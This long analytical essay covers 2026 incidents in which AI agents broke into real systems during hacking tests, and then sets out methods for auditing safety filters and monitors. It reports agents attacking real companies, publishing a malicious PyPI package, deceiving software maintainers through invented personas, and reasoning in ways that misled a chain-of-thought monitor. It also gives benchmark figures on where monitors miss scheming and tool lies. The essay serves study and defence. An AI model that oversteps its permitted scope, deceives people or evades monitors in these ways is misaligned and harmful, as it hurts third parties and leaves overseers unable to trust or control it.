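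The events of 19 July are also evidence that the behaviour was not an outlier. That day, a different internal model, from the same family as OpenAI's forthcoming Astra but with different later training, found material that earlier agents had left on the package server and used it to regain administrator access. The tendency was therefore not confined to the models that attacked Hugging Face, or to OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped tests or faked results. Anthropic, which searched its own logs, and Meta have said that their models hacked real systems during testing.

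Critics have focused on OpenAI's supervision. Before the technical report came out, the blogger thezvi called the incident a "colossal failure of supervision and procedure" in *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace*. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* concludes from the report that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. Forlini (2026) judges OpenAI's monitoring inadequate in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. Fifteen state attorneys general asked for more details, and Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena.

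OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Hindsight does make the alerts look clearer than they were. OpenAI hasn't said how many other alerts its staff handled in those weeks, and dismissing one port sweep would be easier to understand if hundreds of others had turned out to be harmless. That excuse is weaker once the responders had found the message board, and weaker still on 7 July, when OpenAI restarted its tests despite knowing that they had led to a takeover of the server. The critics are right that incident response failed, although better responders would still have had to deal with a badly behaved model.

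### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI removed Artifactory from its research environment, tightened its network controls and stopped all training and use of the research model. It also greatly expanded its chain-of-thought monitoring, in which automated systems check agents' reasoning and actions for signs of cheating, deception or attempts to get past security. OpenAI aims to extend this monitoring to every use of a model connected to tools.

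OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of the monitor detecting something worrying, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If staff can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. CyberScoop reports that unresolved problems will pause the work automatically, which is a stronger claim than OpenAI makes. OpenAI says it is still building a system to shut down tests when nobody responds to a page.

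Under this rule, staff who are unsure now need a good reason to let a run continue. On 27 June, they let the run continue without having explained everything they had found. On 19 July, the agents read the 956 secrets more than two and a half hours after the alert, so a pause within an hour of the alert would have stopped them in time.

The rule alone might not have stopped the run on 27 June, because the staff might have called the port sweep a false alarm when they expected hacking in a hacking test. OpenAI is therefore also defining which behaviours staff must escalate, including attempts to get past boundaries and unauthorised coordination between agents. Under that definition, the message board should have been enough to require escalation.

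OpenAI says its current chain-of-thought monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But the company improved its detection after learning what the agents had done, so the test was easier than detecting a new kind of attack would be. The test also doesn't show whether staff would have acted on the alert. An alert did reach OpenAI's staff on 27 June, two weeks before the breach, and they let the run continue.

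OpenAI also tested its "auto-review" system on records from the attack. In this system, a second model checks actions that need special permission before an agent can take them. It would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI tested. An agent needed many such actions to get into Hugging Face, so blocking most of them would probably have stopped it or at least drawn attention.

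In another experiment, models' tendency to attack systems outside the test could fall by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with the software and standing instructions that OpenAI gives its customers. OpenAI attributes this result to ChatGPT's set-up in one part of its report and to Codex's in another. The experiment changed the software and the instructions together, so it can't separate their effects. A hundredfold reduction might also be too little for a test this large. If the number of attackers fell from 700 to seven, one of them could still find a set of credentials, though it would have fewer agents to share them with.

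OpenAI adds that its usual cyber safeguards would have flagged the agents' work on ExploitGym as unsafe. This is expected, because ExploitGym consists of hacking, and OpenAI had switched the safeguards off so that it could run the test. The auto-review result is more useful, but OpenAI has not published how often auto-review would flag permitted actions in an ordinary ExploitGym run. If it flags those too, staff will have to dismiss most of its alerts, and someone will need to recheck a sample of the dismissed ones for another real attack.

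## Anthropic's review of 141,006 test runs

OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents only after the victim had announced a break-in. In July 2026, Anthropic searched the records of its own hacking tests to check whether its models had done anything similar without anyone noticing. It found that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations, and mostly blamed how the tests had been set up. By September, after running experiments on the same records, it had concluded that the models' behaviour was also misaligned.

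### Six runs in three incidents

Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company examined 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. It found signs of unexpected internet access on the first day and stopped all its cyber tests. By the next day, it had identified six runs in which a model had broken into real systems. Four involved the same company, so Anthropic counted three incidents, the earliest from April. On 27 July, it tried to contact the three organisations. The two it reached had not noticed the intrusions.

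Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. Someone who read 1,000 of the runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of finding any of the six, and reading 10,000 would have raised that to 36%. They would have had to read about 55,000 runs for a 95% chance. Two of the three incidents happened in only one run each, and the chance of finding a particular one of those two would still have been 39%.

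Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that before the review, the company monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but generally did only automated reviews of a sample of transcripts afterwards. To find behaviour this rare, a reviewer has to search every run for a sign of it, such as a connection to an outside address.

In many of the runs, Claude probably solved its task or gave up without using the internet, so the rate of one in 23,500 does not measure how likely Claude is to attack a real company once it gets online.

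### The open connection

All the incidents happened in tests built by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for developers. In each test, the model had to break into a machine in a fictional scenario and retrieve a flag. Anthropic told the models that the environment was a simulation with no internet access, but Irregular's machines were connected to the internet. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies. The prompts also did not limit where the models could look for the flag.

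A source told Axios that the test environments had internet access to show realistically what the models could do, but that the companies had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards (*Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, 2026). If so, one company may have wanted the connection open while the other was telling the models it didn't exist.

Meta has also reported real intrusions during testing. OpenAI disclosed on 4 August that its models had broken into a real website during a test at Irregular. According to Axios, the website had the same name as the fictional company in the test, as in one of Anthropic's incidents. Models from two developers made nearly the same error in very similar conditions, which is good evidence that the conditions contributed to the error.

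Anthropic now asks its testing partners to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". A model that finds a working connection can take the old wording as evidence that the connection is fake, but the new wording still applies.

### How the models reacted to signs that their targets were real

Claude Opus 4.7 had to find the name of a user of a fictional company's chat application. After failing to get it from the intended target, it found a real company with almost the same name and broke into its systems. According to Anthropic, the model eventually recognised in all four runs that the company was real, but carried on. In two of them, it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise. It gained access to several hundred rows of the company's data, and in one run deleted a user's account.

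Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public site where most Python programmers get software, because it expected the fictional company to install the package. It spent most of the run trying to open an account, and at one point looked for money to pay for a phone number. Early on, it reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because it thought the 2026 date on the computers was staged.

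PyPI removed the package less than an hour after publication, but 15 real systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies that scan new packages for malware. One company's system leaked its login details, which Mythos 5 used to get into that company's database. The model assumed the scanners were scripted parts of the exercise.

The third model, which Anthropic uses for internal research, lost its target when the test machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. It spent a long time testing whether the internet it could reach was real, and concluded that this internet was a complete replica. It then scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one company's application. Later, it noticed a real company's name, decided that the company was outside the exercise, and stopped.

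In July, Anthropic noted that the only model to stop was the newest of the three. It thought this was consistent with more advanced models behaving better, but warned that three uncontrolled incidents were too few for it to be confident.

### The incident that the first search missed

The July search used an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts and missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found these runs in August, while collecting records to share with METR. They included a fourth incident, from January 2026, which brought the total to seven runs.

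In that incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target by giving it the same network address as another machine. The model realised the task had become impossible and tried to end it, but the command failed because of a fault in Anthropic's test software. It tried to give up seven more times. It also broke into a third party's machine, collected more login details and read one person's personal information. It raised the possibility that the machine was unrelated to the exercise in only 1% of its reasoning passages, and it didn't ask in any of them whether it had permission.

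Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts from its tests, training and other internal use. It first filtered for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) that this flagged. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. That is reassuring, but a search that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time.

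### Why Anthropic changed its explanation

In July, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", on the grounds that the models had believed, arguably reasonably, that everything they attacked was simulated. At the end of August, it said it no longer thought the problem was purely operational. In its full assessment, published in September, it concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and been reckless, and that its pre-release audits had given it no warning of "misalignment of this severity". It also regretted making such strong claims about what Claude believed when its only evidence was what Claude had said.

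The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* says the cause was not a model deciding to break out. That is true of how the models got online, but most of Anthropic's new evidence is about what they did afterwards.

To test for bias, Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each tool output from the run, one at a time and without the earlier context, and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the outputs likely to be real. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly labelled only 1% as real and had described 72% as part of the simulation.

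This gap probably overstates the bias. The fresh copies had not seen the prompt's statement that there was no internet access, and a model that trusts its prompt has good reason to doubt signs of real access. But enough of those signs should outweigh the prompt. Suppose the prompt made a simulation 1,000 times as likely as the real internet, and each sign was twice as likely to appear on the real internet as in a simulation. Ten independent signs would make the two about equally likely (2^10 = 1,024), and another ten would make the real internet about 1,000 times as likely.

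Mythos 5 took nearly 1,900 actions and, for most of the run, grew more convinced that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic paused the record at different points and asked about harm to real systems, the model acknowledged that such harm was possible in up to 88% of answers soon after it had chosen its plan, but almost never by the time it published the package.

Counterfactual tests are better evidence because they check whether the model's stated belief affected what it did. Anthropic restarted each model partway through its run, changed something it had seen or written, and counted how often it continued.

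| Model | What Anthropic changed | How often the model went on |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, about to commit to its plan | nothing | about 45% |
| | more signs that the internet was real | about 45% |
| | a line stating that the machine was on the public internet | 0% by the original route |
| Internal research model, after noticing the real company | nothing | 94.5% |
| | a fictional name in place of the company's | 100% |
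| | reasoning that began by stating that the target was real | 0% |
| Opus 4.7, attacking the real company | nothing | 69% |
| | a record showing that the business was years old | 67% |
| | a notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | 23%, nearly all of it only reading |
| | a message to the model prohibiting access | 0% |

More signs that the target was real raised the share of replays in which Mythos 5 said it might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the model continued the attack just as often. If a sincere false belief had been the main cause of the attack, weakening that belief should have made the attack less common. Mythos 5 did abandon its original route when a single line removed all doubt that the target was real, although in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to upload the package. It seems to have been willing to risk harming real people, but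 not to harm them knowingly. That can fairly be called reckless, and it is worse than an innocent mistake.

Mythos 5's answers to questions support the same conclusion. When the model admitted some chance of real harm, Anthropic asked why it was continuing. In 56% of cases, it withdrew the admission and insisted that everything was simulated. It stopped or limited what it was doing in only 7%. In one exchange, it lowered its estimate of the chance of real harm from 5% to 2% or less without new evidence. Even a 5% chance of putting malware on strangers' computers is far too high to accept for an exercise.

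Opus 4.7 already accepted that the company was real, so further evidence of that made no difference. Its error was about permission, and in 75% of its answers it said it was authorised. When Anthropic asked who had authorised it to attack a real company's system, it conceded every time that its actions were not permitted. Both models had attacked real companies during an exercise, but they needed different corrections.

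The internal model's decision to stop, the most encouraging part of the July account, turned out to be unusual. In replays from the same point, the model stopped within ten turns only 5.5% of the time. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten turns, it would have about a 43% chance of stopping within 100. Anthropic doesn't know whether the chances are independent, and if they are not, the model might have continued indefinitely.

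When Anthropic added an instruction saying that the same model could end a broken task without penalty, the model always quit within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. The early version of Opus 4.6 had also tried to quit. A working way to quit would therefore probably have prevented two of the four incidents.

A weakness of these replays is that the record still contains the model's earlier misbehaviour, and a model tends to continue what it has been doing. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40% when three turns separated them. Anthropic also looked inside the models for signs of unexpressed doubts and found some, which it considers weak evidence.

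### A test with no permitted solution

Anthropic had never tested its models on a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could be solved only by going outside the stated limits. Its pre-release checks now include one, in which the model gets a misconfigured task on a simulated but realistic internet. Anthropic counts the runs in which the model does something severely harmful, such as faking an identity or breaking into a third party's system. Mythos 5 did so in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, which are both newer models.

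The absolute rates are hard to interpret because the AI system running the test tries to provoke bad behaviour, and nobody knows how often such tasks come up in ordinary use. In every harmful run, the model correctly described at least part of its surroundings as fake. An honest model that recognised a simulation might act the same way. Such a model would still be dangerous if it could not reliably recognise the real internet, and these incidents suggest that it couldn't.

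Putting different models into the same situation is more informative. When Anthropic replayed the moment at which Mythos 5 had committed to its plan, Mythos 5 held back about 23% of the time, Mythos 5.1 about 85% and Opus 5 every time. Anthropic gave all three the same record of the same misconfigured test, so the misconfiguration can't explain the difference. But newer models were not always better. Opus 5 almost never held back when placed at the point where the internal research model began attacking its neighbours on the network.

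Anthropic found no single cause in Mythos 5's training. It had trained two versions of the model, one with exercises that reward accepting that a task is impossible. Staff found the version without these exercises much more usable, and the company chose that one, which it now considers a mistake. In a later experiment, a version trained with more of these exercises showed much less biased reasoning. Many training tasks also take place in simulations, so Claude may have learned to assume it is in one whenever it is unsure.

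### Reasoning that misled a monitor

Anthropic also checked whether its existing monitors would have caught the first three incidents. One monitor, which reviews transcripts afterwards, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because it accepted the model's chain-of-thought reasoning that nothing was real. When Anthropic showed the monitor only the messages and actions, without the chain of thought, it flagged about 50%.

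Removing the chain of thought is not a general solution, though. The same monitor caught the internal research model only because that model had written about the harm it was causing, and it flagged none of the model's actions when shown them without the reasoning. A monitor that reviewed each transcript both with and without the reasoning would have caught both models, but it would also have raised more false alarms.

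Another filter, which blocks dangerous actions in Claude Code, would have stopped 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal model's. Anthropic thinks this may be because the filter's instructions allowed normal hacking exercises, and the attack looked like one.

METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents for an initial eight weeks. It can examine transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it, so its access is much wider than OpenAI allowed after the Hugging Face attack. METR's 5 November report about Anthropic's research, described in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is separate from this investigation.

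### The UK test with deliberate internet access

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident in the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to break into simulated networks. In this case, AISI had deliberately given the models access to the open internet and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, because it wanted to measure the most the models could do.

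On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour. When they reviewed the records, they found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs (3%). Reading ten of the 122 runs at random would have given a 59% chance of finding at least one run with an unsanctioned action.

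In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented people to vouch for the code and sent deceptive messages to the project's maintainers. One maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Scientific American reports that AISI called this its clearest example of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so.

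The internet connection was intentional, so these runs did not have the fault common to all of Anthropic's incidents. AISI did find a different set-up fault in some runs, where a badly written prompt made the agent think it could not solve the task without going beyond its limits. But in others, the agent misbehaved even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the task properly. This behaviour therefore does not require a mistaken internet connection or an apparently impossible task, though either may make it more common.

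The runs were not fully independent, so the 21% is a rough figure. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had created.

AISI is also unsure when, or how fully, the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. After someone warned publicly that the code was malicious, the agent denied it. According to a diagram from AISI's technical report, reproduced in Willison (2026), the agent then planned to delay a supporting comment from its second account so that it would look independent. This shows deliberate deception, but a model that thought the maintainers were characters in an exercise might have deceived them too.

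Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with open internet access and no hacking filters attacked real targets. Those conditions made the attacks possible, but the other five models had the same internet access and none took an unsanctioned action in their 44 runs. Some may have been less capable of such an attack, so this doesn't prove they were better behaved.

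## How to audit a filter

Anthropic could search 141,006 test runs for unnoticed break-ins because it had kept the transcripts. If a filter discards readings before anyone sees them, the remaining alerts can't show how many real events were discarded. An auditor has to estimate that number from other evidence, and every method misses some of those events.

### Records from before the filter

Nearly every other check depends on having a raw copy of every reading, made before the filter acts, though the copy reveals nothing by itself. NASA's team could go back to its low ozone readings because the software had flagged them rather than deleted them. A raw copy can't restore what a sensor never measured, and it is only as trustworthy as its storage. METR found that agents in the Hugging Face attack had altered some of the transcripts it read, so the copy should be stored where the monitored system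 can't change it.

The filter should also log everything it drops or caps, with the original value, the version of the rule and the reason. The simplest way to use this log is to count the entries. If a filter normally drops 500 readings a day and drops 5,000 on the day after an update, either the world has changed, as it had when NASA's ozone flags jumped, or the update has stopped the rule from working properly. Analysts can also use the count to treat missing readings as censored data and partly correct for them.

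However, a log can't show that a reason was wrong. If the filter dismisses an alert because "this is a hacking test", the entry looks the same whether the agent attacked its assigned target or the company's own network. The log also omits readings that never reached the filter. An auditor can detect these by comparing the number of requests the service answered with the number the filter examined. If the service answered a million requests yesterday and the filter examined 980,000, 20,000 never reached it.

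### Reading a sample of dismissed alerts

An auditor has to read dismissed alerts to find out whether the reasons for dismissing them were right. The auditor should choose the alerts at random, because auditors who use their own judgment will mostly pick ones that match their idea of what looks suspicious.

Suppose a filter dismissed 50,000 alerts last month, and reviewers read 300 of them without finding a real event. If a share p of the dismissed alerts were real, the chance of finding none would be (1 − p)^300. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 1%, so the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the dismissed alerts were real. The filter could still have dismissed almost 500 real events. As a rule of thumb, when a sample contains no real events, the 95% upper limit on their share is 3 divided by the sample size.

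| Alerts read, none of them real | Upper limit on the share that are real | Real events that could remain among 50,000 | Reading time at two minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 500 | 10 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 50 | 100 hours |
| 15,000 | 0.02% | 10 | 500 hours |

(The last sample is so large a part of the whole that about 13,000 would be enough, but that is still more than ten weeks' work for one person.)

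If one of the 300 alerts is real, the best estimate is about 170 real events among the 50,000, though the 95% interval runs from about 4 to 920. Finding that one alert is still very useful, because staff can trace the rule that dismissed it and search for similar cases.

Auditors can sample much more efficiently if the filter logs its reason for dismissing each alert. Suppose the filter dismissed 49,000 alerts as duplicates and 1,000 because the agent was taking a hacking test, and 20 of those 1,000 were real attacks. A random sample of 300 from all 50,000 has only an 11% chance of including any of the 20. If the auditor takes 150 from each group, the chance rises to about 96%. The auditor has to guess which reasons deserve extra attention, so some of the sample should still come from all the dismissed alerts.

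A random sample can expose an unexpected kind of error if the error is common enough to appear in the sample and reviewers recognise it.

### Planting known cases

When real events are too rare to sample, an auditor can feed the filter cases known to be dangerous and count how many reach a decision. If 45 out of 50 get through, the estimated recall is 90%, with a 95% interval of roughly 78% to 97%. If the filter passed 90 real events last month, 90% recall means it lost 10, but the interval corresponds to losses of 3 to 25. With 450 out of 500, the interval narrows to between 87% and 92%.

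The planted cases should enter where real readings enter and go all the way to the person who decides. Auditors can easily test part of a system and describe the result as if it covered the whole. Anthropic corrected its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which assesses Claude Mythos Preview, three days after publication to clarify that its red-teaming (deliberate attempts to defeat a safeguard) had covered one key component of the system that monitors training, not the full system.

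Planted cases provide little evidence of how a filter handles kinds of event that nobody imagined, because someone had to imagine each case to plant it. The interval of 78% to 97% accounts only for chance in the choice of the 50 cases. Suppose a fifth of real events are of kinds missing from the auditor's list, and the filter passes only 2% of those and 90% of the rest. Overall recall is then 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 2%, or about 72%, which is below the interval. If half of real events are of missing kinds, recall is 46%. Planting 5,000 more cases of the familiar kinds would narrow the interval but not correct this error. People who did not build the filter may think of other cases, but they can't know when the list is complete.

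### Past incidents and independent sources

Auditors should also run the current rule on records of past incidents, because real incidents include details that nobody would have thought to plant in a test. This is most useful as a routine check after every change to the rule, since it immediately shows when the new version misses something the old one caught.

A replay makes a rule look more effective than it is if the rule's designers have already studied the incident, as with Uber's re-run of the Tempe crash. Keeping some incidents from the designers reduces this problem. The list of incidents is also incomplete, because it contains only those that someone found. Even for incidents like those on the list, a rule that catches 20 out of 20 could have a true recall as low as 86%, since a rule with that recall would catch all 20 about 5% of the time (0.86^20 ≈ 0.05).

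An independent source can reveal incidents the monitor missed. Suppose a monitor flags 40 incidents, staff separately report 20, and 16 appear in both sets. The monitor caught 16 of the 20 incidents staff reported, which suggests a recall of 80%. If its 40 incidents are 80% of the total, there were about 50. The two sources together found 44, so both missed about six. This calculation assumes the sources are independent. If staff and the monitor both tend to notice blatant incidents and overlook subtle ones, they missed more than six.

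Transcripts and network logs are useful together for AI agents, because a transcript shows what the model wrote and a network log shows which machines it reached. A letter to Anthropic published by the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, presses the company about evidence other than transcripts, because Mythos 5 had reached a correct conclusion and then reasoned its way out of it. The letter also objects that nothing in Anthropic's response suggests its own systems would have caught the incidents announced in July, the earliest of which went undetected for about three months.

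### Trying a new rule, and publishing more than one result

Before a new rule takes effect, the organisation can run it silently, recording what it would do while the old rule still makes the decisions. Reviewers then need to read only the cases where the two rules disagree. If the new rule would drop 600 alerts that the old one passes, and pass 200 that the old one drops, reading those 800 shows what the change would gain and lose. A silent trial won't reveal anything that both rules drop, or how staff will respond to the change. Staff who receive half as many alerts may read each one more carefully, or may assume that the rule has already removed the difficult ones.

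When a choice between rules has no right answer, it is best to publish the results under each, as METR did with GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon and Anthropic did when it reported both six runs and three incidents. But this doesn't help if all the rules remove the same events.

### How much current monitors miss

In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) found several kinds of failure for which recall was about 2%, so the 2% used for unfamiliar events in the calculation about planted cases is not as pessimistic as it may have looked.

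The MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution) benchmark tests safety classifiers, which are models trained to label conversations as safe or unsafe, on failures unlike anything in their training. Commercial classifiers have already seen most known kinds of failure, so the researchers trained their own on about 85,000 labelled conversations that left out seven kinds, then tested them on those seven. They set each monitor's threshold to flag 1% of ordinary safe conversations.

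They also added two detectors of unusual inputs. One uses a language model trained on safe conversations and measures how badly it predicts the new text. The other measures how far the classifier's internal activity is from its usual pattern:

distance = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

x is a list of numbers describing the activity during the new conversation, μ is the average for safe conversations, and Σ describes how those numbers normally vary together. For a single number, the distance is how many standard deviations that number is from the average. The combined monitor adds a weighted detector score to the classifier's score. The researchers made the weight as large as they could without reducing recall on familiar failures.

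| Failure | Recall of the classifier alone | Recall with both detectors |
|---|---|---|
| familiar kinds, as in training | 90.8% | 91.1% |
| trying to control the user | 82.7% | 89.7% |
| extreme flattery | 49.9% | 59.9% |
| jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards) | 46.3% | 70.0% |
| scheming | 37.1% | 51.4% |
| hiding the use of a tool | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| lying about a missing or failed tool | 0.6% | 0.7% |
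| writing insecure code | 0.0% | 0.6% |

These results are for classifiers built on Gemma 2 9B, a mid-sized open model. Feng and colleagues report that the detectors raised average recall from 38.8% to 45.7%, but those averages include the familiar failures. For the seven unseen kinds of failure alone, recall rose from 31.3% to 39.2%.

The gain is worthwhile and takes less compute than using a bigger model. In another model family, the best combination with 1.5 billion parameters matched or beat a lone classifier with about 20 times as many parameters. But the detectors hardly helped with the three kinds of failure that the classifier missed almost completely. A lie about a tool may take up one sentence of a long, otherwise ordinary conversation, so it has little effect on an average over the whole text. Training the classifier on more kinds of failure helped with some unseen kinds, including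 scheming, but not with most.

Unusual inputs are often harmless. When the researchers translated safe conversations into Swahili, the classifier alone flagged none of them, but the version with the internal-activity detector flagged 98.4%. Adding 20 Swahili examples to the detector's training data cut this to 7.6% without reducing average recall. A company could therefore use such a detector if its staff reviewed the false alarms and added the harmless ones to the training data. They would have to choose these examples carefully, because each one trains the detector to ignore some kind of input.

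General-purpose language models can also monitor another model's work if prompted to. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 of them on 3,010 samples. Half contained misbehaviour, each paired with a harmless response to the same kind of task. The misbehaviour included breaking safety rules, giving in to a misleading hint, and exploiting loopholes to appear successful. Miss rates ranged from under 10% to about 70%, and models that missed less tended to raise more false alarms (correlation of −0.54).

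The researchers give detailed figures for four of the monitors. Each either gave only a yes-or-no answer or also had to quote evidence for any misbehaviour it reported.

| Monitor | Missed, yes or no | False alarms, yes or no | Missed, with quotes | False alarms, with quotes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 36% | 32% | 25% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17% | 41% | 13% | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15% | 36% | 7% | 58% |
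| Qwen3-14B | 30% | 39% | 20% | 36% |

Asking for quotes reduced misses in all four models. It also reduced false alarms in Qwen3-14B, but the other three raised many more, perhaps because a model told to look for evidence will usually find something to quote.

Training a monitor on examples produced the same weakness as in MOOD. Yang and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to spot insecure code, and its miss rate for insecure code fell from 59% to zero. But the share of loophole-exploiting it missed in coding tasks rose from 49% to 86%. Even when trained on every category, it still missed 70%.

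The researchers mostly chose monitors cheap enough to run on large amounts of text, so stronger, more expensive models may do better. At Gemini 2.5 Flash's lower false alarm rate of 36%, a million harmless actions would produce 360,000 alerts.

### OpenAI's monitoring of its coding agents

OpenAI's published figures suggest far fewer alerts. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, the company says it ran a monitor on its internal coding agents for five months, covering tens of millions of trajectories (records of what an agent did on a task). No real conversation triggered the highest severity level, meant for rare and more serious misalignment such as coherent scheming. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, many of them from deliberate red-teaming, and OpenAI's safety and security teams reviewed them.

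A thousand alerts in five months is about seven a day, so staff could read every one properly, but they can't read all the unflagged trajectories. If there were 20 million trajectories and reviewers read a random 3,000 of the unflagged ones without finding a problem, up to 20,000 real events could remain. Random sampling works for checking dismissed alerts, but it is nearly useless for a set this large.

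The absence of top-level alerts is also hard to interpret without knowing the monitor's recall for scheming. If the monitor caught half of such cases, it would have only a 3% chance of missing all of five cases. If it caught one in ten, it would have about a 5% chance of missing all of 28. Red-teaming can help estimate recall, but only if OpenAI counts the attempts that raised no alert as well as those that did.

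OpenAI also compared the monitor's flags with reports that employees had made independently. It says the monitor flagged every interaction they had reported, and others they had not. This is good evidence that the monitor catches what people notice, but its strength depends on the number of reports. If there were ten, recall for incidents of that kind could still be as low as 74%. Employees are also unlikely to notice careful scheming, so this comparison doesn't test whether the monitor would detect it.

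The monitor reviewed actions after the agents had taken them, though OpenAI hopes a faster version could eventually check actions beforehand. It was also a monitor for coding agents, while the Hugging Face attack came from research runs. Estimates of a monitor's recall don't include places where it hasn't been switched on.

### Anthropic's eleven-month gap

Anthropic had a gap of this kind from May 2025 to April 2026, which it disclosed in its Risk Report of 14 August 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the classifiers the company uses to block conversations that could help someone build a biological weapon did not run on its human feedback platforms, where outside contractors talk to the models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges.

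The traffic carried a software flag, intended only for internal use, that switched off both the blocking and the logging. The classifiers may have been working perfectly, so testing them directly would not have revealed the problem. A log of blocked messages would not have revealed it either, because the log would have contained none from these platforms. Planting a forbidden question on the contractors' platform would probably have exposed the gap on the first day. Comparing the number of exchanges with the number the classifiers had examined would probably have done so too, since the difference averaged about 400,000 a day.

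The Next Web doesn't explain how Anthropic found the gap. In the month the gap ended, an outside tip led the company to discover that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to use models, including Mythos Preview, outside their assigned work. Investigating one problem on these platforms may have led staff to the other.

The raw transcripts still existed, so Anthropic had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, check every message people had sent during the period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's teams had produced 757 of them, and 378 came from red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found a few conversations that could have had both harmless and harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse.

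This was a sensible way to check 133 million exchanges, but it has two weak points. It depends on Sonnet 5's recall, which Anthropic could measure with planted cases. The sample of 30 was also small, and could have contained no concerning transcripts even if there were about 35 among the 378. The label "red-teaming" doesn't settle whether a transcript is concerning, because Anthropic concedes in a footnote that a malicious person could probably have got a red-teaming job with one of its vendors.

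Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, finds short conversations less reassuring in general, because someone stuck on a single problem might need only one good answer. Both are more worried that other gaps may exist, and Anthropic says the discovery increases the likelihood of "other, similar issues unknown to us".

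Anthropic published its first Risk Report in February 2026, while the classifiers were still off. In it, the company did not consider the feedback platforms as a source of risk, and rated the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons as very low. It now says the risk was low rather than very low, a change that ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) calls a "quiet retroactive downgrade". The new rating is more honest, but the episode shows that an audit can examine every system on its list thoroughly and still miss a large system that was left off.

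Anthropic now aims to log all its critical AI development work in one place and have AI search the logs for problems. By the end of August, it had extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most internal use of agents based on its most advanced models. It was also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards.

### Costs and objections

Auditing takes time away from investigating live alerts. A team that can read 300 alerts a week has to decide how many of them should be ones the filter has dismissed. If it spent a tenth of its time on dismissed alerts, it would read about 1,500 a year. If none of those were real, the team could put an upper limit of 0.2% on the share of dismissed alerts that are real. That is probably a good use of the time, since otherwise the team would not know whether the share was 0.2% or 20%.

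Reading harmless alerts for hours also makes reviewers less attentive, and an audit sample may contain nothing else. Mixing in planted cases gives reviewers something to find and measures how much they catch. Suppose the auditor adds 15 planted cases to the sample of 300, and the reviewers recognise 12. They are catching about 80% of the events in front of them, so the upper limit of 500 missed events rises to about 625. The 80% is uncertain with only 15 planted cases, but using it is better than assuming that reviewers miss nothing.

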